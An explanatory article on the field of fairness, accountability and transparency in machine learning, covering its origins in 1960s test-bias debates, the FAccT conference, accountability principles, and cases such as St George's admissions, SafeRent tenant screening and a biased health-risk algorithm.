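# Fairness, Accountability and Transparency in Machine Learning: Origins, Principles and Use in Credit, Hiring and Justice

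## What is the study of fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, and where did it come from?

Fairness, accountability and transparency (FAT, now usually FAccT) is a field of research on automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. Its researchers study how these decisions treat different groups, who is responsible for the harm they cause, and how much people outside the organisation making them can find out about them. Most of the systems they study use machine learning, in which a program derives a rule from past cases instead of following one a programmer wrote. The field took its name from a 2014 workshop and has had a yearly conference since 2018, but several of its central ideas come from a dispute over school and employment tests in the 1960s.

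### One loan decision

Suppose a woman asks a bank for a loan. The bank has records of earlier borrowers' income, savings, job and postcode, and of whether each of them repaid. These records are the training data. Whether a borrower repaid or defaulted is the label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. A real example is the German credit dataset, a public collection of 1,000 records of bank account holders. Many papers about discrimination use it, according to *Discrimination Discovery*, a set of lecture slides from MPI-SWS.

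The model learns from the training data which inputs are associated with default. It then gives the woman a risk score, say 0.34, meaning an estimated 34 percent chance that she will default. The bank still has to choose a threshold, and if it refuses everyone who scores above 0.30, it will refuse her.

She might have repaid. A yes-or-no prediction can turn out in four ways, and an invented batch of 1,000 applicants shows all four:

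| | Would default (200 people) | Would repay (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Bank refuses | 120 true positives | 120 false positives |
| Bank lends | 80 false negatives | 680 true negatives |

"Positive" here means that the model flags the person for the outcome it predicts, even if that outcome is bad. The base rate is the share of the group for whom the outcome occurs, which is 200 of 1,000, or 20 percent. The false positive rate is the share of good payers whom the bank turns away, which is 120 of 800, or 15 percent. The false negative rate is the share of defaulters whom the bank approves, which is 80 of 200, or 40 percent. A lower threshold would catch more defaulters but also turn away more people who would have repaid. A bank can't fill in the whole table from its own records, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

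Race, sex and age are protected attributes, traits on which the law forbids discrimination. If the bank refuses the woman because she is Black, that is disparate treatment under US law. If the model is given her postcode but not her race, and most people in that postcode are Black, the postcode is a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute. A neutral practice that burdens a protected group more heavily without adequate justification has a disparate impact, even if nobody intended it. *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013) describes a rough test that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission applies to employers, under which a practice becomes suspect when the ratio between two groups' results falls below 80 percent. A company that hired 30 percent of its white applicants and 21 percent of its Black applicants would fail the test because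 its ratio is 70 percent.

The two legal ideas can conflict. A bank that set a separate threshold for Black applicants to even out its approvals would reduce the disparate impact but appear to commit disparate treatment.

Researchers have not always used this vocabulary consistently. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) complained in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that the field's rapid growth had produced "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation".

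### The quarrel over tests, 1964 to 1976

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred discrimination by employers and by universities that took federal money, and aptitude tests immediately came under suspicion. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the debate that followed. It points out that a test is structured much like a predictive model, with questions as inputs, a total score that is usually a simple weighted sum, and a cut-off that somebody applies to that score. Much of the mathematics of test fairness therefore applies directly to predictive models.

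T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, gave the first quantitative definition of test bias. Her definition uses a single line that predicts college grades from test scores for all students together. If the line consistently predicts grades that are too low, or too high, for members of one group, the test is biased with respect to that group. Cleary applied this definition to scores from the SAT, the American college entrance test, at three state-supported colleges and found little sign of bias. She identified students' race from an admissions office's data, a list kept by the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), and class photographs. Later and larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to get, an error that favours them under Cleary's definition. However, Hutchinson and Mitchell note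 that the test may be biased and that the grades may be even more biased.

In 1971, Robert Thorndike objected that the debate had taken the outcome measure to be perfectly relevant and unbiased. He also asked whether a test was used fairly, rather than whether the test itself was fair. On his criterion, the number of people a college admits from each group should be proportional to the number in that group who would succeed. If 50 of 100 applicants in one group would succeed and 30 of 100 in another, a college that admits 40 from the first must admit 24 from the second, even if that requires different cut-off scores for the two groups. Thorndike wrote that this definition of fairness and one that judges each person by predicted success "will always be in conflict".

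Richard Darlington put the rival definitions into one notation the same year. Here *A* is group membership, *R* is the test score, *Y* is the real outcome, and ρ is the correlation between two of them. Each definition fixes how strongly the score may correlate with the group. The last column of the table gives this correlation when the outcome correlates at 0.2 with the group and at 0.5 with the test score.

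| Definition | Required ρ(A,R) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | ρ(A,Y) ÷ ρ(R,Y) | 0.4 |
| Thorndike's | ρ(A,Y) | 0.2 |
| Group has no effect on score once outcome is known | ρ(A,Y) × ρ(R,Y) | 0.1 |
| Score unrelated to group | 0 | 0 |

Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions agree only if the test predicts perfectly or if group and outcome are uncorrelated. The formulas also expose something odd in Cleary's. The worse the test predicts, the more closely its scores may follow group membership and still count as fair, until the required correlation passes 1 and no test can meet it. (Hutchinson and Mitchell believe that the restatement of Cleary's and the third definition holds only for normally distributed variables, a condition Darlington did not mention.)

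More definitions followed. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that people who would succeed should have the same chance of selection in every group. Machine-learning researchers arrived at the same formula in 2016 and called it "equality of opportunity". By 1976 the subject filled a whole issue of the *Journal of Educational Measurement*, but work on definitions then nearly stopped. Researchers had found no technical reason to prefer one definition over another, and several concluded that the choice depended on values not stated in the formulas. The dispute outside the profession was broader, with the Association of Black Psychologists calling for a moratorium on standardised tests in 1969 and the NAACP doing the same in 1974. In 2001 Cole wrote that the research had produced no clear procedures for avoiding unfairness. Hutchinson and Mitchell, at Google, recounted this history as a warning when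 machine-learning researchers were several years into a similar burst of definitions.

### Programs that decide

While that debate was dying down in the United States, a London medical school began using a computer program to choose which applicants to interview. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) described the case in *A blot on the profession*, a *British Medical Journal* editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms from automated systems. Dr Franglen, a member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School, wrote the program, hoping to save work and remove inconsistencies between assessors. He studied how the staff made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores correlated 90 to 95 percent with the panel's gradings. By 1982 it did all the initial screening.

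The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from racial minorities were less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic record. Two senior lecturers reported this to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986. The commission found that the school might have refused interviews to as many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants a year purely because of sex or racial origin. It published its report on 25 February 1988, and the school accepted that the allegations were proven, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard, *St. George's Medical School* (1988).

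Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program added no new bias and only reflected what the staff already did. It improved on them in one respect, because a written formula can be inspected in a way that a panel's habits cannot. But many staff did not know what the program contained, and those who did failed to report it. St George's also admitted more minority students than most London medical schools. Twelve percent of its students had names that the editorial called non-European sounding, against 5 percent at Westminster Medical School, so nobody could tell how the selection worked from the share of minority students alone.

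Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum set out a general theory of such cases in *Bias in Computer Systems* in 1996. They called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others, and they sorted bias by its origin. Preexisting bias comes from institutions and attitudes that existed before the software, as at St George's. Technical bias comes from the design, for instance when an airline reservation system ranks flights so that some carriers' flights rarely reach the first screen. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or their circumstances no longer match what the designers assumed. Friedman and Nissenbaum wanted systems to be judged on freedom from bias as well as on reliability and accuracy.

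Computer scientists began to look for discrimination in data about a decade later. *Discrimination aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008) showed that removing protected attributes from a dataset does not guarantee fair decisions, and tested its method on the German credit data. The longer version, *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* (Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, 2010), contains a worked example. A program goes through a lender's past decisions and lists every rule it can find and how often each one holds. Suppose the lender rates 25 percent of New Yorkers a bad risk but 75 percent of Black New Yorkers. The rate for Black New Yorkers is three times as high, and the analyst decides what multiple to treat as unlawful.

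If race is deleted from the records, the program finds only that the lender gives a bad rating to 95 percent of people from postcode 10451. According to census data, 80 percent of the people there are Black. Out of every 100 people from the postcode, five escape the bad rating. Even if all five are Black, the other 75 of the 80 Black residents still get it, which is 94 percent, or about 3.7 times the city's rate. Lenders once marked out whole neighbourhoods for refusal, a practice known as redlining, and this calculation detects it without records of anyone's race. It assumes that the people in the lender's files resemble the residents counted in the census.

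*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) started from a newspaper report about credit cards. An advertising network sorted visitors to a website into 66 market segments by browsing history, location and shopping, and the lender Capital One used the segments to decide which card to show each visitor. This risked steering, the illegal practice of guiding minority customers towards worse offers. The paper proposed that a system should treat similar people similarly. Let *d*(*x*,*y*) be the distance between two people, *x* and *y*, for the task at hand, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system assigns each person a probability of each outcome, and the two sets of probabilities may differ by no more than *d*(*x*,*y*). If two applicants are 0.1 apart in creditworthiness, their chances of seeing the better card may differ by at most ten percentage points.

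Dwork and colleagues also explained why equal proportions are not enough. A firm could show the better credit card to the right share of a minority while picking the members least likely to want it. The researchers' own proposal needs a measure of how similar two people are, but leaves open who decides it. They suggested a regulator or a civil rights organisation and wanted the measure to be public, but conceded that obtaining one was among the hardest parts of the scheme.

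Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, began studying the subject after seeing an ad beside her own name that read "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" She had no arrest record. She then searched for 2,184 full names of real people on two websites and recorded the public-records ads that Google delivered. On the site that showed more of these ads, a name given mostly to Black babies was 25 percent more likely to bring up an ad suggesting an arrest than one given mostly to white babies. The word "arrest" appeared in 81 to 86 percent of the main advertiser's ads for the names DeShawn, Darnell and Jermaine, compared with 23 to 29 percent for Geoffrey, Jill and Emma.

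Those names were near the ends of the range. Dustin, a mostly white name, scored 81 percent and Aisha, a mostly Black one, 30 percent, so the pattern holds only on average, with many exceptions. The cause was also unclear. The advertiser said it had given Google the same texts for groups of last names, regardless of first names, which would suggest that the disparity came from how Google chose among them. Sweeney found the disparity entirely from outside the system, through a structured test of its behaviour that researchers now call an algorithmic audit.

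### From a workshop to a conference

In January 2014 President Obama ordered a 90-day review of "big data", the large-scale collection and analysis of personal information. In the resulting report, the White House concluded that these technologies could cause "societal harms beyond damages to privacy", including unintended discrimination, and called for more technical expertise to stop such discrimination. In response, Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organised a workshop called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) that December, at the main annual conference on machine learning. The announcement, NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, quotes the report at length and lists questions for engineers. How can a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, stay accurate while losing its discriminatory bias? Which formal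 definitions of fairness are meaningful? Can a model be expressive and still easy to interpret? Can a model stay accurate once the public knows which signals it relies on? How can engineers test whether an existing model complies with a policy? The workshop's organisers later issued a set of principles for accountable algorithms.

Barocas worked on the legal side with Andrew Selbst. Their article *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, published in the *California Law Review* in 2016, showed how discrimination can enter at each step of building a model, through the choice of what to predict, the labels and the sample, the selection of inputs, and proxies. An employer could also use a model to hide deliberate discrimination. Barocas and Selbst found that Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, was poorly suited to these problems. Its disparate treatment doctrine mostly covers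 intentional discrimination, and discrimination through a model is often unintentional. Its disparate impact doctrine allows an employer to defend a practice as a business necessity, and an employer whose model does predict job performance has a good claim to that defence, even when the model predicts well partly because of past injustice. The workshop had focused on how to remove bias from a classifier, and the article made it harder to assume that existing law already defined that bias.

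Public attention grew in 2016 with the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, and the workshop outgrew its host. The first stand-alone conference, called FAT*, met at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018. The asterisk stood for the various fields whose workshops the conference brought together. In their announcement, FAT* (2018), the organisers promised more than 450 attendees, 17 peer-reviewed papers and six tutorials. Sweeney and the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman gave the keynote addresses. One of the two prize-winning papers measured the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, and the other studied a model that helps a Pennsylvania county screen reports of child maltreatment.

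The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing, has published the proceedings of the *ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (FAccT)* since 2019, according to dblp's list for the conference. The conference changed its name from FAT* to FAccT immediately after its 2020 meeting in Barcelona, according to a historical note from ACM FAccT.

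### What the field studied, and who paid

In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) read and classified the 224 papers from the conferences of 2018 to 2021. Fairness figured in 69 percent of them, and accountability and transparency in 26 percent each, though a paper could count under more than one heading. Most of the fairness papers dealt with unequal outcomes between groups, and few asked whether the procedure itself was fair. Work on accountability mostly proposed auditing tools and industry standards for organisations to apply to themselves, with very little on regulation or its enforcement. The evidence was also narrow. Of the 75 papers that used a ready-made dataset, nearly half relied on one of three: census records of adult income, the COMPAS data, or the records of 1,000 German bank customers that Pedreschi and colleagues had used in 2008. Only 23 of the 224 papers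 brought original empirical data.

Laufer and colleagues also sent a questionnaire to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers. Sixty (6.5 percent) replied, and none of those who stated their politics chose conservative or libertarian. Respondents rated the conference 3.95 out of 5 for exposing them to other disciplines and 3.11 for how mixing disciplines affected peer review. Some found the work too technical and too American, and others had met open disdain for engineers. The survey shows that these complaints circulated in the field, but too few people replied to establish how common they were.

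Corporate influence was a recurring worry. Google and Facebook Research had helped pay for the first conference, along with the MacArthur Foundation and others. In 2019, Microsoft Research employed one of the two general chairs, one of the two programme chairs and one of the seven members of the executive committee. Critics in the survey argued that companies could gain a false sense of legitimacy by adopting the field's milder proposals, and that some questions are hard to ask inside a company. They wanted stricter disclosure of funding and fewer corporate researchers among the organisers. Other respondents replied that industry employs many good researchers and that the conference should find a way for them to contribute.

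In December 2020 Google forced out Timnit Gebru, co-leader of its ethical AI team, after a dispute over a paper on large language models, though the company described her departure as a resignation. Two months later it fired the other co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, who had written the history of test fairness with Hutchinson. The conference suspended Google's sponsorship in March 2021. Under its sponsorship policy, all contributions go into a general fund and sponsors have no say over the programme. Its 2022 and 2023 websites each have a page on disclosing funding sources.

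It is harder to establish whether corporate funding changed the research. A critic of that funding would expect the emphasis on self-governance over regulation, but a conference that grew out of a machine-learning workshop might well have developed the same emphasis without the money.

The field has since paid somewhat more attention to the subjects that Laufer and colleagues found missing. The conference issued a statement on AI harms and policy in 2023, and its executive committee has published others on AI in warfare and on technology and human rights. The meetings in Athens in June 2025 and Montreal in June 2026 each lasted four days, twice as long as the first conference. The invited speakers in Athens included the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, who works on AI regulation, the psychologist Molly Crockett and the statistician Kristian Lum. Those in Montreal included Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist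 who studies how people work with machines, and Joelle Pineau, who used to lead AI research at Meta.

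## What do the three principles ask of those who build and use a system?

Fairness, accountability and transparency each describe a relation between people rather than a property of software. Fairness concerns how decision-makers treat the people affected, especially whether they treat some groups worse than others. Accountability is a duty to answer to somebody for those decisions. Transparency means giving others the information they need to check the treatment and demand answers.

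### Answering to somebody

Accountability is the vaguest of the three words. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, complained that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which is about the European Union, defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be one person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body such as a court, a parliament or an audit office.

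The process has three stages: the actor informs the forum, the forum questions the actor, and the forum passes judgement. The actor may then face consequences, such as a fine, a veto or just bad publicity, and somebody other than the forum may impose them. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot punish anyone but still get people redress. Some scholars think that reporting and debate are enough to count as accountability. Bovens disagrees, because without possible consequences the actor is only handing over information.

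Under this definition, accountability requires more than transparency. A company that publishes its code informs everyone, but no particular person or body has to read the code, or question and judge the company. At St George's, some staff knew what the admissions program contained, but nothing happened until the Commission for Racial Equality acted as a forum.

### The FAT/ML principles

In *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, published by the FAT/ML workshop, Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues addressed developers and product managers. They started from the premise that a human is always responsible for a decision that an algorithm makes or informs, so "The algorithm did it" is no excuse. They listed five principles of equal importance and proposed that developers write a Social Impact Statement showing how they meet each one.

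| Principle | What developers should do | A question in the Social Impact Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Give people a visible route to redress and name an insider who must fix problems promptly | Who can order changes to the system at each stage? |
| Explainability | Explain decisions, and the data behind them, in non-technical terms | How much of the data sources can you disclose? |
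| Accuracy | Find, log and report sources of error and uncertainty | What are the realistic worst cases? |
| Auditability | Let outsiders probe and review the system | Can the public do this, or only a designated third party? |
| Fairness | Avoid discriminatory or unjust effects across demographic groups | Which groups might gain or lose? |

Developers should review the statement at least three times (during design, before launch and after launch) and publish it when the system goes live. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Making algorithms accountable*, Diakopoulos and Friedler explained that "responsibility" here concerns redress, public dialogue and the internal authority to make changes, and "is not a statement about legal responsibility". The researchers deliberately left some terms loosely defined so that the principles would fit many settings. They left out privacy because they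 thought others had covered it well.

### A tenant-screening score

In the spring of 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat and received an email saying that a "third-party service" had turned her down, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. The service was SafeRent Solutions, which scores rental applicants. Banker & Tradesman's *Legal Liability When an Algorithm Screens Tenants* reports that SafeRent uses credit histories, bankruptcies, overdue accounts, payment records and evictions to estimate how likely an applicant is to default on a lease. Louis had a poor credit history, but she also had a government housing voucher that guaranteed most of her rent.

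A Social Impact Statement for such a score would begin at the design stage, when the developer chooses the label and the inputs. Developers have to ask whether they have considered other sources of data, and they have to talk to people who know the setting. A housing adviser could have told them that a public agency pays most of a voucher holder's rent, so an old credit-card debt is weaker evidence that the landlord will go unpaid. Louis and her fellow plaintiffs later alleged that SafeRent had ignored this. They also argued that relying on credit data particularly hurt Black and Hispanic voucher holders, who have lower median credit scores.

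Before launch, the developer should check a random sample of the records by hand and publish the error rate. If 12 of 300 eviction records belonged to someone else, the published rate would be 4 percent. The developer should also compare error rates across groups, for instance the share of reliable tenants the score would reject among Black, Hispanic and white applicants. Also before launch, there should be a plan for explaining refusals, because an email that mentions only a third-party service doesn't tell applicants why they were refused.

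After a system launches, applicants need a way to report mistakes to someone with the power to correct them. Louis sent references from two landlords showing that she had paid her rent on time or early for 16 years. The management company replied, "We do not accept appeals", and said it could not override the result. SafeRent argued in court that it should not be liable because landlords made the final decision. The Social Impact Statement requires a named person to take responsibility, but it gives no rule for dividing that responsibility between a company that sells a score and the landlord who relies on it.

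A federal court eventually served as the forum. In July 2023 it held that the Fair Housing Act applied to SafeRent and that the claim of disparate impact was plausible, according to the Department of Justice's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)*. The company settled for about $2.3 million in November 2024 without admitting fault, so no court decided whether the score discriminated. A Social Impact Statement could have exposed the problem earlier, but it could not have replaced the court, because developers write it themselves and face no penalty for a poor answer or for not writing one. The OECD's catalogue entry for the principles lists no use cases, but this is weak evidence of neglect because the catalogue depends on users to report them.

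### How other bodies took up the ideas

ACM SIGAI's *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017) lists the seven principles that the ACM's US and European policy councils issued in a joint statement in May 2017: awareness of bias, access and redress, accountability, explanation, data provenance, auditability, and validation and testing. Most overlap with the FAT/ML list. Stuart Shapiro, who chaired the US council, warned in ACM's *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias* that following the principles "cannot guarantee that there will be no biased algorithms".

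Baeza-Yates and Matthews (2022), in *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems*, led a revision with nine principles. It added security, maintenance and carbon emissions, and warned against explanations that merely rationalise a decision afterwards. Its largest departures from the earlier texts concern three subjects:

| | FAT/ML principles | ACM, 2017 | ACM, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
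| Privacy | Left to other documents | A reason to restrict access to data | Part of a principle on security and privacy |
| Trade secrets and gaming | Sensitive information may call for a designated auditor | Can justify limiting access to qualified people | Can justify the same limit, but not a limit on third-party scrutiny |
| Whether to build the system | No principle | No principle | Part of the first principle, legitimacy and competency |

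Governments adopted similar language. In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, agreed the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It groups fairness with human rights and privacy, and has separate principles for transparency and accountability. Under the transparency principle, people harmed by an AI system should get enough information to challenge its output. The accountability principle makes those who develop and run AI systems "accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems", as quoted in JD Supra's *AI Watch*. It does not name a forum to which they must answer, although Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum.

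In the United States, the ACM sent its 2017 statement to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, which was drafting guidance for organisations that build or use AI. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary. It treats "accountable and transparent" as one characteristic of a trustworthy system and "fair, with harmful bias managed" as another. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other subjects. NIST is still revising the framework, and it is unclear how much of the guidance on fairness will remain.

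### Dependence and conflict

The NIST framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) states that "accountability presupposes transparency". Both ACM statements hold institutions responsible for an algorithm's decisions even if nobody can explain in detail how it reached them. These positions are compatible because holding an institution to account requires some information, but not always the same kind. A court can use a record of who applied and who got a flat to find that a landlord turned away far more Black applicants than white ones, without knowing how the applicants were scored. An applicant who wants to correct a mistake needs to know which inputs counted against her. Fairness also depends on transparency, since outsiders who can neither see the results nor test the system cannot tell whether it discriminates.

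Companies often resist disclosure because a rival might copy the system or applicants might game it. *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Diakopoulos, 2016) replied that companies rarely need to publish source code. Carmakers disclose crash-test results without revealing how they engineered their cars, and towns publish restaurants' inspection scores without their recipes. A company could likewise publish its system's error rates. That would help a regulator or a journalist, but Louis would still not have learned why she was refused.

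Diakopoulos also thought companies exaggerate the danger of gaming. People cannot game an input they have no control over, and if credit agencies revealed their criteria, people could game their scores only by behaving responsibly with money. This holds when the input is the conduct the lender wants. But a score might favour applicants with a certain kind of email address because past borrowers who had one happened to repay. Once that rule is public, anyone can open such an account, and the score will predict repayment less well. Gaming is therefore most worrying for inputs that a company would struggle to justify to applicants anyway.

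For government systems, Diakopoulos proposed a law that would let the public submit test records and see the results. A journalist could enter two records that differ only in race and compare the outcomes, and the agency would not have to disclose its code. This test would catch direct use of race but miss a proxy such as postcode. The two records would have the same postcode and so get the same score, even if scoring by postcode put one race at a disadvantage.

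The conflict between fairness and privacy is harder to avoid. To compare error rates by race, a developer has to know people's race, and many organisations do not record it. US credit rules generally forbid lenders to ask, with mortgages as the main exception. In the SAT study, Cleary used class photographs to get round the same problem. A developer can guess race from names and addresses, but this puts some people in the wrong group and means guessing a sensitive trait for everyone.

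Small groups make the problem worse. If a landlord's files contain only 40 reliable tenants from some minority, each wrong refusal moves that group's false positive rate by 2.5 percentage points. More data would make the estimate more stable but would intrude on more people's privacy. NIST warns that when data are sparse, techniques for protecting privacy can reduce accuracy and so affect decisions about fairness. Under its framework, organisations measure such trade-offs and decide for themselves which value to put first.

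### A fair, accountable and transparent atrocity

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) is a satire in the form of a case study. It applies the three principles to an invented company, Logan-Nolan Industries, that turns old people into food. An algorithm searches social media and communications data for people with few social ties, and a second program picks out those who look over 60. Drones then collect them for processing into "a fine nutrient slurry".

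The researchers begin with fairness. They test the system on 900 images of employees and their relatives, who have consented through their employment contracts. It selects 44.6 percent of white cisgender men to be killed, but 33.3 percent of white cisgender women and 1.1 percent of white non-binary people. The engineers then gather photographs and social data on 3,000 more people, mostly from the groups the system had overlooked, and retrain it. The rates now range from 41.2 to 56.9 percent. The rate for white cisgender men is still 44.6 percent, so the gap narrows only because the system selects more people from the other groups. Collecting the extra data also requires the company to put more people under surveillance, which again brings fairness into conflict with privacy.

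For accountability, the drone gives each person ten seconds to object, and a customer-service operator hears the appeal. Relatives have 30 days to complain afterwards, and if the company made a mistake, it supplies another elderly person at a discount. For transparency, the drone lists every variable it considered and the person's score on each. The company also runs a website where anyone can try the model and promises not to sue researchers who audit it.

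A strict auditor could still fail the system. The improved version spares 43.1 percent of Latino cisgender men and 58.8 percent of white non-binary people, a ratio of 73 percent, which fails the 80 percent test. Appeals go to the company's own staff, so there is no independent forum like the court in Louis's case. But more data would repair the ratio, and a government that approved of the scheme could set up a tribunal to hear appeals. The company would then pass both tests and go on killing people. Keyes and colleagues make this objection themselves near the end, conceding that their approach treats every failure as a fault of implementation and leaves out the question of whether killing the elderly is wrong in principle.

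The best reply is that nobody meant the principles to settle whether a system should exist. Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues wrote for people who were already designing one, and their fairness principle is about comparing its effects across demographic groups. This defends the principles, but it also means that a company cannot cite a good review as proof that its product is acceptable. Baeza-Yates and Matthews similarly warned that transparency "should not be used to legitimize a system".

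Later guidance does address whether a system should be built at all. The ACM's 2022 statement requires that a system be widely regarded as legitimate by the people it affects, and rules out projects with no clear scientific basis, such as inferring personality from faces. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) calls for an initial "go/no-go decision" on whether to design, develop or deploy a system. Both leave that decision to the organisation that wants the system, so Logan-Nolan would be judging its own proposal. It took a lawsuit to limit where SafeRent could use its score. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) reports that, for five years under the settlement, landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant does not hold a publicly funded housing voucher.

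## How does a model take on human bias, and when does it make it worse?

A model inherits a disparity when it reproduces a gap between groups that was already in its training data. It amplifies the disparity when the gap in its output is wider than the gap in the data. Suppose an employer used to promote 30 percent of its men and 20 percent of its women. A model that recommends the same percentages inherits a gap of 10 points, and a model that recommends 35 percent of the men and 15 percent of the women doubles it. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which deals with automated scoring of English learners' work, expresses this as a subtraction:

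BiasAmp = Δ(model) − Δ(data)

Each Δ is the difference between the two groups' rates. The second model's Δ is 20 − 10, or 10 points. The first model's Δ is zero, but that model may still be unfair because the old promotions may have been unfair.

### Routes into the model

A model takes on human bias most directly when its training labels record past human decisions, such as the selection panel's gradings at St George's. Amazon's recruiting tool later learned from past hiring in a similar way. A model trained on supervisors' ratings predicts how a supervisor will rate someone, which may differ from how well that person works.

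Other labels record real events that are poor proxies for what the decision-maker wants to know. A court interested in future crime has data on re-arrests, and a health system interested in illness has data on bills. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) uses the term "label bias" for a systematic difference between the recorded outcome and the true one.

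The sample can also be unrepresentative. Standard training reduces the average error over all examples, so a small group has little influence on the result. A training set might contain 950 essays by native speakers and 50 by English learners. A change to the model that corrects 10 errors on the native speakers' essays and creates 5 on the learners' essays lowers the average error, but it raises the learners' error rate by 10 percentage points.

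Some inputs are less accurate for one group. Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, vary in accuracy across racial groups because of differences in skin, according to *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*. A model that uses their readings reproduces the error. Random errors also do harm. If a test measures one group's ability less precisely, a model that relies on it will wrongly reject more of that group's able members and accept more of its weak ones. Thin or faulty credit files have this effect on some borrowers.

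### Deleting race

When a lender deletes race from its data, the size of the remaining racial gap in approvals depends on which proxies are left. Suppose a lender's staff approved 70 percent of white applicants and 50 percent of Black applicants with the same finances. Two postcodes supply 100 applicants each. The first has 80 Black applicants and the second has 10, and the rest are white. The lender deletes race and trains a model on the old approvals. The model learns an approval rate of 54 percent for the first postcode and 68 percent for the second. These rates average 55.6 percent for Black applicants and 65.5 percent for white applicants, so about half of the original 20-point gap survives. White applicants in the first postcode get the same low score as their Black neighbours. A second proxy, such as surname, would restore more of the gap.

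Companies still defend their models by saying that they leave out attributes such as race. PredPol sells police forces forecasts of where crime will happen, based on the location of past crimes. In a segregated city, location is a proxy for race. Yet PredPol has said that leaving out race data "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations", as The Markup (2021) reported.

Sometimes a model needs the protected attribute to correct a bias. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, give the example of teachers who write weaker college recommendations for students of one race. If these letters rate the students one point too low on a ten-point scale, a model that is given race and later college grades can learn that a 7 for one of these students means the same as an 8 for anyone else. Without race, the model would treat every 7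 alike and pass on the teachers' bias. US discrimination law often forbids decision-makers to consider race, and Kleinberg and colleagues thought the legal position in this example unclear. The correction also depends on a sound label, which here is the college grades. If the college also graded these students unfairly, a model given their race could reproduce that unfairness more exactly.

### A program that predicted cost in place of illness

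Large American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to find suitable patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. The software gave each patient a risk score based on a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race. At the hospital studied, patients in the top 3 percent of scores qualified automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling anyone else above the 55th percentile.

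Outside researchers can usually see only a commercial system's results. Obermeyer and colleagues also had its inputs, its label and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, so they could check how ill people with the same score turned out to be. At the automatic cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

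The cause was the label, which was how much each patient would cost. The software's scores were about equally well calibrated to cost for both races. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggested other reasons for the lower spending, including transport, competing demands from jobs and childcare, mistrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes.

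To estimate how many places this cost Black patients, they ran a simulation. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A real model is unlikely to achieve this, because the swaps used patients' actual health in the year that the software was trying to predict. The researchers therefore trained three new models, again without race, that differed only in their label:

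| Label | Black share of the top 3 percent | Share of all costs in the top 3 percent | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

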